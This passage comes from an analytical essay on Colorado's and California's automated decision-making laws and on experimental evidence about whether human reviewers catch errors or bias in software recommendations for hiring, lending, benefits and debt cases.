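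The act also leaves out many of the people whose cases appear in earlier sections. It lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but the department says the act does not apply to state and local governments, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily. A state agency that repeated Michigan's automated fraud findings would therefore not have to offer a review under the act. Most health insurers and providers are also exempt, except as employers.

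A courier locked out of a delivery app might face two more obstacles. The act covers work only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes fraud prevention, including identity checks.

For now, even the attorney general cannot enforce the act. A federal court order in *xAI v. Weiser* bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on a motion by xAI to block it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). xAI has until 17 December, 28 days after the rules were adopted, to file that motion, but the law firm noted on 27 November that xAI might not file. The rules were also not yet final in early December, because they take effect 20 days after publication.

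The act still takes effect on 1 January. While the order lasts, companies will have duties that nobody can enforce, because the act made a single official responsible for enforcement.

### Too broad or too weak

Businesses mostly object to the timetable and to the number of tools covered. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months after the final rules are published, or else a grace period or staged deadlines (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber replied that this was not binding. It also wanted a narrower presumption of material influence and an estimate of the costs.

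The complaint about time is reasonable, since the department adopted the rules only six weeks before the act takes effect, but the 60-day period for correcting violations and the court order make the complaint less urgent.

The technology trade association CCIA (2026) argued that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. It wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act when a human keeps full authority over the decision. That would save companies a lot of paperwork, but it would also exempt tools used by a manager who has full authority but always accepts the software's recommendation.

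Consumer and worker advocates have the opposite concern. In a presentation to Colorado legislators before the rewrite, supporters of strict disclosure rules predicted that companies would exploit any narrow definition. They cited New York City's hiring law, which covers only tools that replace or dominate human decisions. They said employers had almost entirely ignored it. Colorado's presumption addresses part of this criticism, but it does not help an applicant whose employer never sends the disclosure. The attorney general is unlikely to find many such employers with so few staff.

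### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California finalised rules on automated decisions in 2025, and companies must comply with them from the same day, 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a company must either let people opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal to a human who can overturn it. Colorado offers no opt-out. An opt-out keeps the software out of the decision, but people have to choose it before they know the result. An appeal is probably cheaper for companies, because people who are happy with the result have no reason to use it.

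California's rules cover far fewer decisions. They apply to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They don't cover a decision if a person with authority to change it understands the software's output and analyses it along with other relevant information. However, Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) notes that the rules cover opportunities for independent contractors, which might help some couriers.

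Our job applicant could be worse off in California. An employer there does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess candidates' ability to do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

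## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct errors

Colorado's act requires a reviewer who considers the evidence and does not default to the software's output, and California exempts some decisions that a capable person has analysed. Both states assume the reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption, usually by giving some people faulty or biased recommendations and comparing their decisions with those of people who received none.

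### Professionals choosing whom to hire or fund

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

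One group of professionals decided alone. A second group saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the gender gap but did not reduce the nationality bias. Participants who used the discriminatory system favoured men, even though they had read the warning.

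Participants did not follow the systems closely, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system.

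A reviewer can ignore most of a system's advice and still pass on its bias. A small but consistent influence over thousands of decisions was enough to reverse which gender the group preferred.

### Screening equally qualified candidates

People followed the software much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington experiment. The analysis covers 528 US adults recruited online and 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, which let the researchers discard the answers of people who weren't paying attention.

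The table shows how often participants chose more White candidates than candidates from the other group, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| The software recommended | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no software) | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly candidates from the other group | 25% | 23% |
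| Only candidates from the other group | 9% | 14% |

The moderate bias imitated the preferences of real language models, and participants reproduced it almost exactly. They resisted only the most extreme bias, and only slightly.

The design made it difficult for participants to resist the software's biased recommendations. The candidates were equally good, so following the software never meant choosing a worse one, and each participant saw the most extreme bias only once. A system that picked two of the four candidates at random would choose both White ones one time in six, so a single recommendation gave little reason for suspicion. The experiment shows that a recruiter handling one vacancy is unlikely to detect this kind of bias. It provides less evidence on whether a recruiter would reject a clearly better candidate on the software's advice.

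### Benefit rules and language models

Questions in benefits work usually have a right answer, which makes deference easier to measure. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profit organisations, who advise claimants but do not decide claims, on the rules for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, either alone or with a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions at levels from 53% to 100%, so the results don't depend on any particular model's accuracy.

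Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without chatbot suggestions. The best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and the worst raised it by eight. But 35 questions sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, which cut accuracy on them from 38% to 18.5%. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds on the easy questions among these, which most caseworkers could answer unaided.

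Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly, and each time they overruled it, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Adding a human check to a very accurate system can therefore increase errors.

The results were better when the software showed its evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt collection cases in Los Angeles, where 6% of defendants respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court must check the debt buyer's paperwork without hearing the other side. The researchers trained 66 law students to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the claim was too old. Half the reviews used an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant recommended an answer on each requirement and linked it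 to passages in the case file.

Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time. In the 18 reviews where the debt buyer had asked for too much, assisted students caught the problem 17 times and unassisted students 11 times. Assisted students sometimes accepted the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them.

The students could click on a quotation and see whether it supported the recommendation. The caseworkers saw a suggestion with no source and had been asked not to look anything up. The students plausibly did better because they could check an answer quickly, though other differences between the experiments may also matter.

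### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on software. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable awareness of it, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Awareness may not achieve much, since in the Washington experiment even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices when the software strongly favoured one group. The Joint Research Centre's warning didn't prevent discrimination either. However, everyone in that group of participants received the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the results would have been worse without it.

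Some reviewers defer because they have no independent way to tell whether the software is right. The Los Angeles caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to how accurate it was (a correlation of 0.04). They said they followed it about 70% of the time, and agreement did not differ significantly between more and less accurate chatbots. Telling them to be more sceptical would probably have made them reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

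*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Giving a statistical model additional information made it better at predicting these judges' decisions and worse at predicting those of the weaker judges. The better judges may therefore have been making good use of information that the algorithm lacked.

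Reviewers are also short of time. The Los Angeles court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a debt case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. Trained research assistants took 14 minutes. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for judgment, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough to require rejection.

Unassisted law students rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They had up to ten minutes per case, but they also had a checklist and knew they were taking part in a study, so the result cannot be attributed to the extra time alone.

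There is less direct evidence about fear of blame. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Loan officers have reason to be cautious, because if they overrule a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender can trace the loss to them, but nobody sees the good loans that a cautious officer turned away.

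Reviewers may also overrule the software for bad reasons. *Man and machine* cites sentencing research in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the judge departed from the algorithm's advice. This doesn't prove prejudice, because judges may have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals' stated preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices just as much with a system as without one. A reviewer's own bias can therefore affect decisions even when the system is fair.

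### What the number of overrides can tell us

A low number of overrides can have several causes, including rules that make overrides difficult. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. People in the third profile were less likely to receive help, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

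Clerks who rarely changed a profile under these rules may still have been dissatisfied with it. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Unemployed people had even less influence than clerks. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling deprived them of a right of appeal. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

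Judges, by contrast, often override algorithmic recommendations. But frequent overrides aren't evidence of good review either, because evaluating a reviewer requires knowing how often the overrides were right. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals constantly disagreed with the system and earned no more than those who worked without it.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green finds that people cannot do the job the policies give them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look legitimate.

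Suppose an agency wants to buy a fraud detector that often flags innocent people. When critics object, the agency replies that an employee will check every flagged case, and it buys the system. But the employee has four minutes per case and sees little except the score. When a false accusation comes to light, the agency can blame the employee who approved it, while the managers who bought the system and the company that sold it escape responsibility.

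Robodebt's revised process and Michigan's investigations had much the same weakness, since the staff relied on averaged income just as the software did.

*Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that human oversight serves purposes beyond correcting errors, including accountability and empathy. Someone who has lost a benefit may well want to explain their situation to a person. But if that person cannot change the decision, sympathy does little to make up for the lost money.

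The law can influence how well human reviewers do their job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that laws already affect whether humans stay in the process, often with bad results, and they warn policymakers against simply adding a person to address concerns about an algorithm. The Los Angeles experiment supports the hope that the law can improve human review, since people with enough time, a clear task and visible evidence caught most of the software's errors.

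Much of Green's point still holds despite this reply, because few agencies have shown that their reviewers work under such conditions. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposes testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm. That seems a reasonable condition for letting an agency cite its reviewers as a safeguard.

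Green also criticises human review after the decision. The objection is weaker in this case, because a complaint gives the person affected a chance of correction they would not otherwise have. It still partly applies if an agency treats the right to complain as a reason not to fix the system for everyone else.

### When somebody has complained

In nearly all these experiments, people saw the software's recommendation before making a first decision, and nobody had disputed the recommendation. A reviewer who receives a complaint knows that someone thinks the result is wrong, and often has new documents. Freiesleben and colleagues show mathematically that decisions based on additional evidence should, on average, be wrong less often. This assumes that the reviewer uses the evidence properly, which Equifax's agents often did not.

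Complaints also change how far a reviewer should trust the software, because its mistakes may be overrepresented among them. The caseworker experiment gives a sense of how much this could matter. On the 35 questions with some wrong suggestions, caseworkers answered 72.9% correctly after a correct suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one. If a share *q* of the suggestions is correct, then

accuracy with suggestions = 0.729*q* + 0.185(1 − *q*).

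When *q* is about 0.36, this equals the 38% that caseworkers achieved alone. Above that, suggestions help on average. If only 20% were correct, accuracy would fall to 29%. A lender's software might be right for 90% of all applicants but only 20% of those who complain, so advice that helps staff make first decisions could mislead the same staff when they review complaints. The threshold will differ for other tasks, particularly those with only two possible answers.

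Direct evidence on reviews after a complaint is scarce. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a paper on software for handling appeals in online retail, analyses 27 appeals, 19 of which succeeded. Reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps in the successful appeals and 2.0 in the others. That fits the idea that hurried reviewers tend to leave decisions alone, but reviewers may have investigated the successful appeals further because they looked promising from the start. Also, 27 cases from an online marketplace are a weak basis for conclusions about loans or benefits.

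Professional tennis offers a distant comparison, in which a machine reviews human decisions. When a player challenges an official's line call, a camera system called Hawk-Eye decides. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) notes that officials make their first calls knowing that a challenge may publicly reverse them, so the value of review depends partly on how it changes those first calls. Researchers can measure this change in tennis because the cameras record where every ball landed, whether or not anyone challenged the call, whereas lenders have no comparable record of whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

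### Changes that might improve review

Pointing reviewers to the relevant evidence has the best experimental support. In the Los Angeles experiment, it helped students most when they had to search a long file for particular facts, such as the date of the last payment or the balance of the debt. In a credit dispute, software could show the reviewer the page of the complainant's bank statement that contradicts the lender's record.

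Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's output is popular, but its effects are less certain. *Man and machine* cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People who have already committed to a judgement may be hard to sway, so they may resist good advice as well as bad. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a study of loan decisions, describes deciding before seeing the advice as a widely adopted procedure in this research. All of its participants followed that procedure, so the study cannot show whether it improves the result.

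Wilson and colleagues had people take a test of unconscious bias before they screened CVs. The share of choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, so employers should not rely on such a test yet.

None of these experiments tested a second, separate reviewer. The Los Angeles figures nevertheless show what one could gain or lose. An unassisted student missed 27% of the cases that should have failed and wrongly rejected 18% of the valid ones. If two students worked independently and either could reject a case, then

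missed defects = 0.27² ≈ 7%, and wrongful rejections = 1 − 0.82² ≈ 33%.

The second reviewer would catch most of what the first missed, but would also nearly double the number of valid claims rejected. The second reviewer would catch less if both relied on the same misleading score.

Audits can show whether these changes work in practice. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest examining reviewers' overrides for signs of bias, and an audit should also include decisions that reviewers left alone. Worledge and colleagues had three research assistants independently check each of 188 judgments that a court had granted, and took the majority view on each requirement. They found that 4% should have been refused outright and 10% were for too much money. Each check took about 14 minutes, for a total of roughly 133 hours. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for judgment a year.
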